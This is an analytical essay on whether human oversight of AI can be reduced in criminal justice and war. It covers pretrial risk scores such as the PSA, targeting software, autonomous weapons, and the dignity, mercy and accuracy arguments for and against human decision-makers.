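# Human Oversight of AI in Criminal Justice and War: Whether Less Human Involvement Is Justified

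## How AI enters court and battlefield decisions, and what role is left to people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the part that people keep in a decision when software advises on it or carries it out. In criminal justice and war, these decisions include whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, how long a prisoner serves, and whom a missile hits. American courts have used statistical scores in such decisions for years, and armed forces now use software to find and rank targets. A person nearly always makes the final decision in court, and usually does in war. People disagree about whether this should continue. Some hold that only humans should make such decisions, others that machines should make them wherever they do it better, and some critics doubt that a human check protects anyone.

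Most AI software used for court and battlefield decisions is a decision-support system, which recommends, for example, a target or a bail decision that a person may accept or reject. In court, it is usually a risk assessment instrument, which scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

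### Scores in the courtroom

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists the common decisions in a criminal case: whether to stop and frisk someone, whether to arrest or issue a citation, whether to release the arrested person before trial, what to charge, whether to convict, and what sentence to impose. Algorithms could inform any of these, but in practice they appeared most often at sentencing and at the first hearing after an arrest, where a judge decides on release. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department map of risk assessment tools, also covers jail, prison, parole and probation.

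Scores can affect defendants before they see a judge. According to the New Jersey Association of Counties, the state's bail reform lets police and prosecutors consult a defendant's score when choosing between a summons and a warrant. The New Jersey Attorney General's *AG Directive 2016-6* (2016) explains that a warrant sends the defendant to county jail for up to 48 hours while staff prepare a recommendation on release. For parole decisions, the state guidelines in the Pennsylvania Code and Bulletin combine two ratings. The first is a risk category based on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 54, where 0 to 19 is low. The second rates the prisoner's readiness for release on 11 factors, which officials identify before and during an interview.

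The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest of these instruments to examine because its makers publish every weight. Unlike a modern language model, it is a table of points that anyone could add up on paper. Its designers drew on about 750,000 past cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists many counties as well.

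The PSA uses nine factors to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again before the case ends, and to be arrested for a violent offence in that time. An arrest counts even if the crime is never proven. Age is the only demographic factor; the PSA does not use race or gender.

Suppose that police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and one missed hearing, last year. He has never served a sentence behind bars. The weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points, with a dash where a factor does not count towards an outcome:

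| Factor | His answer | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current offence violent, and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
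| Any earlier conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing before that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

A second set of tables converts the totals for missed hearings and new arrests to scores from 1 to 6. For example, three or four points for missed hearings become a 4, and seven or eight points for new arrests become a 5. The tables convert the violence total to a yes or no, with a yes starting at four points. Court staff look up the record but may not add up the points themselves, because the initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand to avoid human error.

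Each jurisdiction turns these scores into advice with its own grid, which matches every pair of scores to a level of supervision. In California, Tuolumne County (2024) uses a grid that matches a 4 and a 5 to Release Level 3 of four. The man would go home with court reminders, monthly checks of his criminal record, monthly check-ins and whatever else the judge ordered. If he had been 23, he would have had two fewer points, which would have lowered his score for new arrests from 5 to 4 and put him on Level 2, which has no check-ins.

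The same score means different things in different places. Tuolumne County's grid gives a person who scores 5 a 55 percent chance of staying free of arrest, a figure taken from the places where the developers built and tested the tool. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives 74 percent for the same score, but its grid would put this man on the strictest of three levels, with weekly check-ins.

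Local policy can also turn a score into a recommendation of jail. If the man had one earlier jail sentence, his total for new arrests would be nine points, which converts to a score of 6. In Tuolumne County, a 6 would place him at Level 4, with in-person check-ins. In New Jersey, the state Supreme Court's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) attaches "No Release Recommended" to a 6 on either scale, provided the charge is serious enough for the law to allow detention. The tool's sponsors object to this use. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to abandon frameworks like New Jersey's, arguing that scores should not by themselves justify detention and that a grid should be used only after a judge has decided to release.

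Sometimes the dispute is mainly about a label. In 2023, officials in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, renamed the top cells of the grid from "Detain/Max Conditions" to "PML 4", the highest monitoring level. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that the supervision itself did not change.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the PSA, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and years in the area. The judge could follow the recommendation, change it or ignore it.

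### From finding a target to striking it

American military doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts find something that may be a target, for instance in drone video or intercepted calls. They fix it by establishing what and where it is, then track it so they don't lose it. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law and the rules of engagement, and ask a commander to approve the strike. A crew then fires, which is the "engage" step, and analysts assess the result.

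A decision-support system speeds up the work around the decision. It can search video for a type of vehicle, connect scattered reports about the same phone or house, follow a moving object, rank possible targets, suggest a weapon and estimate the damage. Maven, an American system, and Lavender, an Israeli one, are examples. Faster searches do not by themselves speed up the commander's approval, so more targets wait for the same few people to consider them.

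An autonomous weapon system selects targets and attacks them itself. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark calls these the "critical" functions because they lead most directly to violence. He sees little concern in a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself if people still choose what it hits and when it fires. He contrasts this with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. People decide beforehand where the Harpy may fly and for how long, but it then finds, selects and attacks targets on its own, without needing a link to an operator.

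Governments disagree about what "autonomous" means. The American definition, which matches the one above, covers weapons that already exist. When Enemark wrote, the British government reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", so it could say that it had no autonomous weapons and planned none.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers, soldiers and engineers describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the process of making a decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The judge with the PSA printout is in the loop, and so is a commander who approves each target that software proposes. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on American warships detects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready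 to halt it. Release and sentencing have no obvious counterpart, since judges do not supervise automatic rulings and veto the ones they reject.

When a human is out of the loop, no person can approve or stop an individual decision. The Harpy is the usual military example. The closest civilian example is in Kentucky, where the state's Supreme Court has allowed pretrial officers to release some people charged with minor, non-violent offences without a judge's review if their risk scores are low enough. An officer still applies the rule, which can be used only to release people.

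This vocabulary is convenient but imprecise. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop using it. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, points out that a person's place depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, a judge using the PSA is in the loop if the process is deciding on release, but nobody is in the loop if the process is producing the score. Military cases are even harder to classify. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft to fly alongside a piloted fighter, whose pilot would be "calling plays", as a former Air Force secretary put it. One could describe that pilot as in the loop or on it, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who gives only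 the initial order to be out of it.

DiNapoli also complains that the terms set no standard of quality, which seems to me the more important complaint for policy if the terms are to serve as a safeguard.

A person counts as "in the loop" whether they glance at a screen for a second before pressing "approve" or spend an hour on the file.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to supply the missing standard. It is the demand that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system for its use of force to be their decision. No agreed legal definition exists. Enemark proposes five signs of it:

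- People control the critical functions.
- They can step in soon enough to matter.
- They do not trust the machine too much.
- Someone can fairly take the blame for a wrong.
- The system's design secures all this, so that nobody can hand control to the machine by flicking a switch.

Nearly everyone can accept a list like that because it doesn't specify how much time is enough or how much an operator must understand. A deeper disagreement is about when control has to happen. The Harpy stays within limits of time and place that people have set, but Enemark considers this insufficient because people may walk up to the radar after launch, and the weapon is apparently not built to call off its attack if they do. DiNapoli, who wants the Defense Department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, would let that control be exercised by various means and at different stages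 of a system's development and use, so testing and limits set before launch can count for more. Governments that endorse "meaningful human control" may therefore disagree about whether a particular weapon meets that standard.

### Formal power and real control

Human involvement can shrink in two ways. A government can remove people's formal power to decide, as when a weapon picks its own target or a rule releases a defendant without a judge. Or people can keep that power but lose the time, information or attention they need to use it. This leads to nominal oversight, in which a person formally decides but cannot or does not judge the machine's output.

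An officer who reviews ten proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has 48 minutes for each. If faster software raises the number to 480, the officer has one minute for each, even though no regulation has changed and a human still approves every strike. Reviewers may also lack information, as when a judge sees a score but not the record behind it. Even with enough time and information, their attention can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Enemark adds that people overwhelmed by a fast and confusing situation may feel they have no choice but to trust the output.

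Nominal oversight is already common, but removing people's formal power to decide is rarer, especially in courts. Even enthusiasts for the PSA present it as an aid. Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using it, but not as a substitute for case-by-case judgment. Armed forces feel more pressure to go further because they need to act quickly. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told US senators that the military had to move from having a human "in the loop" to having one "on the loop". In 2024 the Defense Department's chief AI officer, quoted by DiNapoli, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

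Whether less human involvement is justified depends on the decision, which part of the human role is removed, and what human performance the machine is compared with. Releasing a defendant with a low risk score without a hearing differs from jailing one with a high score, and attacking a radar station differs from attacking a person. The part removed may be the approval of each case, the power to stop the machine, or a review that had already become a formality. A machine may do better than a tired judge with a few minutes per case but worse than the same judge with an hour and the full file. Enemark warns that supporters of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with people's poor record in war rather than with how well people could behave, so the standard for machines would fall if human conduct got worse.

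## The view that a person must decide

Some people want humans to keep making these decisions because they think machines are not good enough at them. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urges governments to act because the technology endangers civilians. That reason would no longer apply if the weapons endangered civilians less than soldiers do. Others hold that a person should decide even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) states that principle in its title and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

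Defenders of the principle give different reasons for applying it in war and in court. They appeal to the dignity of the person under attack and the soldier's freedom not to shoot in the case of war, and to what the state owes defendants before it takes away their liberty in the case of court.

### Dignity

The dignity argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who kills or imprisons people must still treat them as human beings.
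2. That requires some grasp of what the person stands to lose.
3. A machine has no such grasp. It compares sensor readings, or a criminal record, with a pattern.
4. So to let a machine select someone for death or prison is to treat that person as an object, even if the selection is correct.

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wrote that an autonomous weapon may turn a human being into "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". A target facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch supports, objects that the weapons reduce people to "data points". Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, extends the argument to law in general. He holds that any system of justice for human beings has to rely on human reason, so "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes".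 Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so the flaws of human judges are not enough to justify replacing them.

The fullest reply is *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen. Heller points out that most killing in modern war already fails the test. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet never see the people under their bombs. A Brimstone missile searches for a tank with a particular radar signature. On Heller's account, most people killed in drone strikes belonged to groups of men whose names the attackers did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern. One drone pilot compared killing people to squashing an ant. Soldiers at close range do little better, since most of them are thinking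 about survival during a firefight.

Heller also argues that the third step misdescribes what happens. In his view, an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote and decides nothing itself, so a human being has decided to kill and can feel the weight of that decision. The ICRC had anticipated this argument in 2018, saying that whoever activates the weapon does not know which target it will hit, where or when, and so forms no intention about any particular attack. Heller answers that the same is true of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which pursues any submarine within range, and of barrage fire, which fills an area with shells.

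Some critics of autonomous weapons appeal to the victim's dignity and say that people suffer more if a machine kills them. Heller doubts this, because someone under shellfire cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Victims who could tell might prefer the machine, because it is likely to kill quickly and because pleading with a person who could spare you but won't causes a particular anguish.

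Heller's comparisons show that autonomous weapons would not bring a new kind of indignity into war, but they don't show that the existing kind is acceptable. Someone who takes dignity seriously could conclude that signature strikes were wrong too. That position would condemn much of what modern armed forces do, and few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue for it. The comparisons also apply much less well to courts. Bombing is already impersonal, but a defendant normally stands in front of the judge and would lose that personal contact if AI replaced the judge.

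Heller thinks that further argument cannot settle whether death by machine is dehumanising, or whether avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken deaths.

### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) make an argument that does not depend on what machines can understand. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But they note that those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants and never oblige them to, so the number of deaths depends partly on how often someone who may lawfully shoot decides not to. A weapon that fires whenever a target meets its criteria removes that decision. An army of perfectly law-abiding weapons could always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

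Their main example is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He once saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and did not fire. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several similar stories about soldiers who spared a lawful target, whom he called a "naked soldier".

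Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on the soldier's choice itself. A soldier who can refuse remains more than a part in a machine, and a person under fire can hope that the outcome is still open. The story can also be read as a case for compassion, but they do not rest their argument on that, because soldiers also feel rage and hatred, and a defence of human emotion has to accept those too.

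In 2024, a swarm of ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers without anyone choosing them individually. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the drones' maker as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Somebody chose to launch the drones, but mercy like Orwell's depends on a detail that appears only at the last moment, and by then nobody could act on it.

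One objection is that soldiers who are free to spare people are also free to murder them. Heller cites a count of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed, and argues that soldiers are far more likely to carry out an unlawful order than to refuse it. He adds that mercy is rare, since about 90 percent of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy in combat. Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. In one of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 saw a German enjoying the spring weather and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

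One reply is that cruelty does not require strong emotion. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, points to colonial wars and genocides in which the killers sorted people into categories and killed them methodically, often without passion. Emotionless machines would remove some causes of atrocity but make this kind of killing easier. Another reply is that an army could preserve a soldier's freedom to spare people while removing the freedom to kill unlawfully. Software could block fire at anyone who is not a lawful target, and the soldier would keep only the power to refuse. With such a weapon a soldier could spare the man with the trousers but could not shoot a prisoner. This would greatly weaken the objection from cruelty, although it would still allow favouritism, since a soldier might spare only people who look like his own family, and it assumes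 software that reliably recognises a lawful target.

The claim that choice matters whatever the motive faces a harder problem. Shany and Shereshevsky say that a target may hope to live because of compassion "or even due to sheer whim". But engineers could build a weapon that spared one lawful target in ten at random. The outcome would be uncertain and the target could hope to live, yet hardly anyone would think that this restored humanity to war. If it does not, the reason for sparing someone must matter, and the argument has to rely on compassion, which brings its own problems. Defenders of the argument can still say, correctly, that the soldier has lost agency, but the argument then protects soldiers more than the people they aim at.

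The argument also requires little of the person who decides. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the formal ability to refuse enough, even if the person is under great pressure to agree, because courts already hold frightened, exhausted soldiers responsible for what they do. Their objection therefore largely doesn't apply to decision-support systems, since somebody can always reject the recommendation. Even an officer with one minute per target would meet this standard. But an officer who never looks at the man on the parapet will not notice his trousers, which leaves almost no basis for the hope that the argument is meant to protect.

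### Ramos, Scharre and Petrov

Real cases help to separate mercy from other things people do well or badly. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. His men fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

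Ramos concludes that a person should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. He argues that computers lack the kind of judgment needed to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and that software might have caught the contradiction in his reports that day.

His story does little to support his conclusion, and it does not bear on Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, because nobody in it held back. An experienced leader trusted evidence that was wrong, a kind of mistake that better machines might prevent. But Ramos, unlike a weapon, could tell his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. That matters for the accountability gap, the worry that nobody may be answerable for a wrong done by a machine.

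A story from another former Ranger fits much better. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports a talk by Paul Scharre, who later led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2004, by Burt's (2018) dating, a girl of five or six circled Scharre's team with a herd of goats on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. The soldiers realised that she was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. As Scharre understands the rules of war, this made her a combatant whom they were allowed to shoot, and a robot that followed those rules would have shot her. His team never considered shooting her, and they moved away and regrouped somewhere safer (Burt, 2018).

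Here the law permitted a killing that was plainly wrong, and people saw that it was wrong. Scharre asks how anyone could specify in advance when a lawful killing would be wrong. Programmers could easily write a ban on shooting small children, but they would also have to think of every other case, and no list would have included Orwell's man. This is a serious difficulty for a weapon that works from fixed rules, but less serious for systems that do not. A current language model given a description of the girl and her goats would very probably advise against shooting her. That doesn't show that anyone could trust it to do so in every such case, at speed and from sensor data, but it suggests that the ability to tell what is lawful from what is right is not limited to people.

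Stanislav Petrov is the most famous example of a person who refused to follow a machine. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He could not be certain, but he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles.

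Petrov may have helped to prevent a nuclear war, and his case is a good reason to keep a person between an imperfect sensor and an irreversible act. But he acted because he doubted the warning, not out of mercy for a legitimate target, and a perfect sensor would have given him no reason to doubt. His case also shows how much a human check depends on the person. An officer who knew less about how a nuclear attack would begin, or who trusted the computer more, might have passed the warning on.

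### A hearing, reasons and a judge

Unlike soldiers under fire, defendants can speak in their own defense. The argument for human judges starts from the claim that the state, before it takes away people's freedom, owes them a hearing, reasons, and a judge who is accountable for the decision.

A hearing is worth having only if it can change the result. A simple scoring tool such as the Public Safety Assessment fails this test, because nothing a defendant says about a new job or a sick parent will alter the score. A language model does not have this limit, since its recommendation can change in response to a plea in ordinary words. A defender of human judges therefore has to argue that taking a plea into account is not enough, and that the listener must be someone who knows what a year of life is worth. This claim relies on the dignity argument, which is stronger in this setting.

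The duty to give reasons raises a different problem, because software can now write them. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use AI to draft rulings on appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The stated aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get a hearing, written reasons and a human signature, but perhaps no person would have thought the case through. These are administrative appeals, but a criminal court could adopt the same procedure. Anyone who believes that people are entitled to a human decision has to explain why such a ruling would not count as one.

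Some of the accountability a human judge provides can come after a machine has made its decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge such decisions, modelled on the legal guarantee of fair procedure. If a person hears the challenge, the defendant may get much of what a human judge would have provided at the start.

The most thorough sceptic about all this is an American law professor, Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. Huq asks what could justify a general right to have a person decide, in place of a fully automated process, and examines four possible grounds:

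- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People might have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons.
- Machine decisions might lack proper reasoning, or fail to treat each person as an individual.
- Automation might harm society more widely.

Huq finds that none of these grounds supports a general right to a human decision. Accuracy cannot, because it is a reason to use the machine wherever the machine is more accurate. The grounds in the middle describe features of a good procedure, which a human decision may lack and a machine's may have.

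Huq also argues that the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people choose what a system predicts and what data it learns from. The dispute is therefore about when people take part. In one of his examples, an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance. A conscientious official discovered the mistake by looking into the result. Taylor needed somebody to examine the decision afterwards, which is different from having a person make it.

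Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk of arrest are later arrested. Huq also intends the right to address unfair procedure, privacy and discrimination. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* argues more broadly that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Huq thinks machine decisions are feasible where there are many similar cases and good records of how earlier ones turned out. This includes the predictions in bail and sentencing but excludes many of the questions that trials now settle.

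Public opinion may matter here in a way that philosophical argument does not. Shany (2023) observes that people who won recognition for new human rights relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. People sometimes prefer a human decision even when it is worse. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and, under pressure from residents, went back to human choices that found far fewer.

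Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested the preference in two experiments published in 2022. They described legal proceedings to members of the public and asked how fair they were, varying whether a person or an AI decided, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand. People rated the AI's proceedings as less fair. But a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and an AI judge that offered both could seem as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The gap had more to do with doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than with a belief that only a human judge could understand the party's point of view.

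These results count against the claim that the public regards a human judge as essential to justice. Much of the resistance to AI judges seems to be an objection to bad procedure, and it may fade as people see machines do well. The results do not show whether an AI judge would be fair, because people can feel well treated by an unfair court, and those who rate a short description have not lost their own liberty.

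### What a perfect machine would change

Suppose a weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always obeyed the law. Human Rights Watch's warning about civilians would no longer apply, nor would the lessons that Ramos and many admirers of Petrov draw, because they all depend on errors. The claim that soldiers' compassion protects civilians would no longer apply either, since the weapon would never attack civilians on purpose.

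Shany and Shereshevsky's argument would at first grow stronger as weapons improved, because the more reliably a weapon does everything the law permits, the less room it leaves for anyone to show restraint. They concede that the argument would weaken if engineers could build restraint into the weapon, though they see few signs that governments plan to do so. They also suggest that such restraint would still follow preset instructions. This last point is less convincing than it sounds, because a person whose life the weapon spares has little reason to care whether the restraint was programmed.

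The dignity argument would still hold, since it never depended on mistakes, but writers disagree about whether saving enough lives could outweigh it. One group of philosophers whom Heller quotes suggests that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh the fact that the weapons do not act for the right reasons. Another group insists that no improvement in technology could outweigh dignity. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might even be a duty to use them. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could override their case. So the leading defenders of human decision mostly treat it as very valuable but not absolute, and their dispute with the other side is partly about how much better than people the machine must be.

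It is harder to say what a perfect machine would be in court. A program that predicted without error who would be arrested again would settle much of the question of whom to release before trial. But a sentence also depends on what someone deserves and how much mercy to show, which an accurate prediction can't determine. Two judges who agree on every fact about a burglar may still disagree about whether he should serve one year or three, and nothing that happens later will prove either wrong.

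## The view that machines should decide where they do better

Some people want machines to make certain decisions about liberty and life because human mistakes do so much harm. An innocent person who is shot dead is no better off if the soldier took the decision seriously, and a harmless defendant loses the same months in jail whether a judge or a program misjudged the risk. Thought Economics' *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms* quotes Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who studies errors of judgment, as saying that if lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces bias and inconsistency, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

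The argument has four steps:

1. What matters most is to have as few wrongful deaths and wrongful detentions as possible.
2. In some tasks, a machine makes fewer of these mistakes than a person.
3. In those tasks, a person with the power to overrule the machine adds mistakes.
4. So a rule that requires such a person costs lives or liberty.

The argument applies task by task, and it can support keeping a person involved. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, holds that safety cannot be the reason for keeping a person in the loop if the weapon works better without one. Davidovic also thinks an army obviously ought to have a person confirm each target where that is safer.

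In *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025), an economist writes of preferring an algorithm to an unknown judge if a loved one faced a bail decision. Many people would probably agree, but most of us want a relative to be released more than we want an accurate decision, so someone who knew that the judge was lenient might well choose the judge.

### What to count

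Defenders of dignity reject the first step, but even people who accept it must decide which mistakes to count. A court could eliminate wrongful detention by jailing nobody, but some of the people it released would hurt others. However accurate the predictions are, someone has to decide how many days in jail are justified to prevent one robbery.

The total number of civilian deaths also depends on how many wars there are. Heller, who defends autonomous weapons against most of their critics, thinks the most persuasive objection is that they make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers die. He adds that sparing civilians would remove another reason for governments to hesitate. If the weapons halved civilian deaths per war but governments fought three times as many wars, civilian deaths would rise by half. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century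 also made it easier to go to war. That is a fair answer to people who object only to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't make the extra wars less likely.

### Soldiers as they are

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army helped fund, bases his case on how badly soldiers behave. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when they didn't need to. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

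Arkin thinks robots could do better for several reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It can carry sensors that see through walls, and combine reports faster than a person can. It need not share the human tendency to force new evidence to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also record crimes by the soldiers beside it.

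Arkin doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly, but he argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that there might be a moral duty to use them if they spared more civilians than soldiers do. He expects robots to manage this "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, and he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

Several of the advantages Arkin describes apply to any robot, including one that a person steers. The operator of a remote-controlled machine is also out of danger and able to wait. Arkin points out that people who kill from far away may stop thinking of their targets as human. Still, a survey of troops fighting on the ground is better evidence for replacing soldiers with robots than for taking the decision away from a remote operator.

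Heller argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper, and that no such soldier exists. In one pair of studies, simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and abuse from superiors impaired the thinking of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would. In other research, anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 percent, and anxious police officers deciding whether to shoot were wrong almost 20 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as calm ones. Heller finds little evidence that training can prevent these effects.

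He also thinks the law requires less insight into other minds than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier who means to surrender has not done so until he gives a sign, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. On this view, a machine mostly has to recognise clothes, objects and gestures.

Heller concedes that a person would do better than a machine in some cases. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, Heller accepts that a person would be better at seeing that this is a game. But he doubts that the person would manage it after 36 hours without sleep, with fighting all around and a friend just killed. His concession may also be out of date. In 2023 he thought that common sense in machines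 was probably decades away, but current models can often interpret such a scene from a description, as with Scharre's girl and her goats. A weapon, however, would have to interpret it from shaky video.

Heller has good evidence that people perform badly in combat, but much less about how machines perform there. He cites a commercial product that recognises some types of gun with nearly 95 percent certainty. Suppose that a system correctly classifies 95 percent of both armed and unarmed people, and that it scans a town of 10,000 where 100 people carry rifles. It will flag 95 armed people and 495 unarmed ones, so more than four in five of those flagged will be unarmed. A soldier with the same error rate would do no better, but an army can't know how many civilians a weapon will kill without testing it among civilians.

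### Proportionality and unfamiliar situations

The laws of war also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Armed forces already have methods for estimating the harm, which engineers could build into an autonomous weapon. Heller admits that the advantage is harder to estimate and that the comparison may be between very different things, such as a town's vital infrastructure and a tank with four soldiers. He answers that soldiers have no reliable way to make these judgments either, that an army can use the weapons where there are few civilians, and that a more accurate weapon causes less harm to weigh.

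Heller's last two answers are good, but the first undermines his own case, because nobody can show that machines get more judgments of proportionality right if nobody can say which ones are correct. Heller also says that the judgment would be easy for a weapon sent after someone like Osama bin Laden, because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. But it is easy only because a person has already decided roughly how many civilian deaths the target is worth.

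Another difficulty is that algorithms rely on patterns in past events and, as Conversable Economist notes, may be bad at predicting how a new chain of events will unfold. Arkin's point about self-preservation partly answers this, since a robot in an unfamiliar situation can hold fire and ask for help. This works only if waiting is safe and the robot can tell that the situation is unfamiliar. Software can be confident and wrong about situations it has never encountered, but so can people, including new recruits with little experience.

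### Limits set before launch

An army can also avoid many hard judgments by choosing where and when to use a weapon. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that such limits can make even an out-of-the-loop weapon permissible and keep it under meaningful human control.

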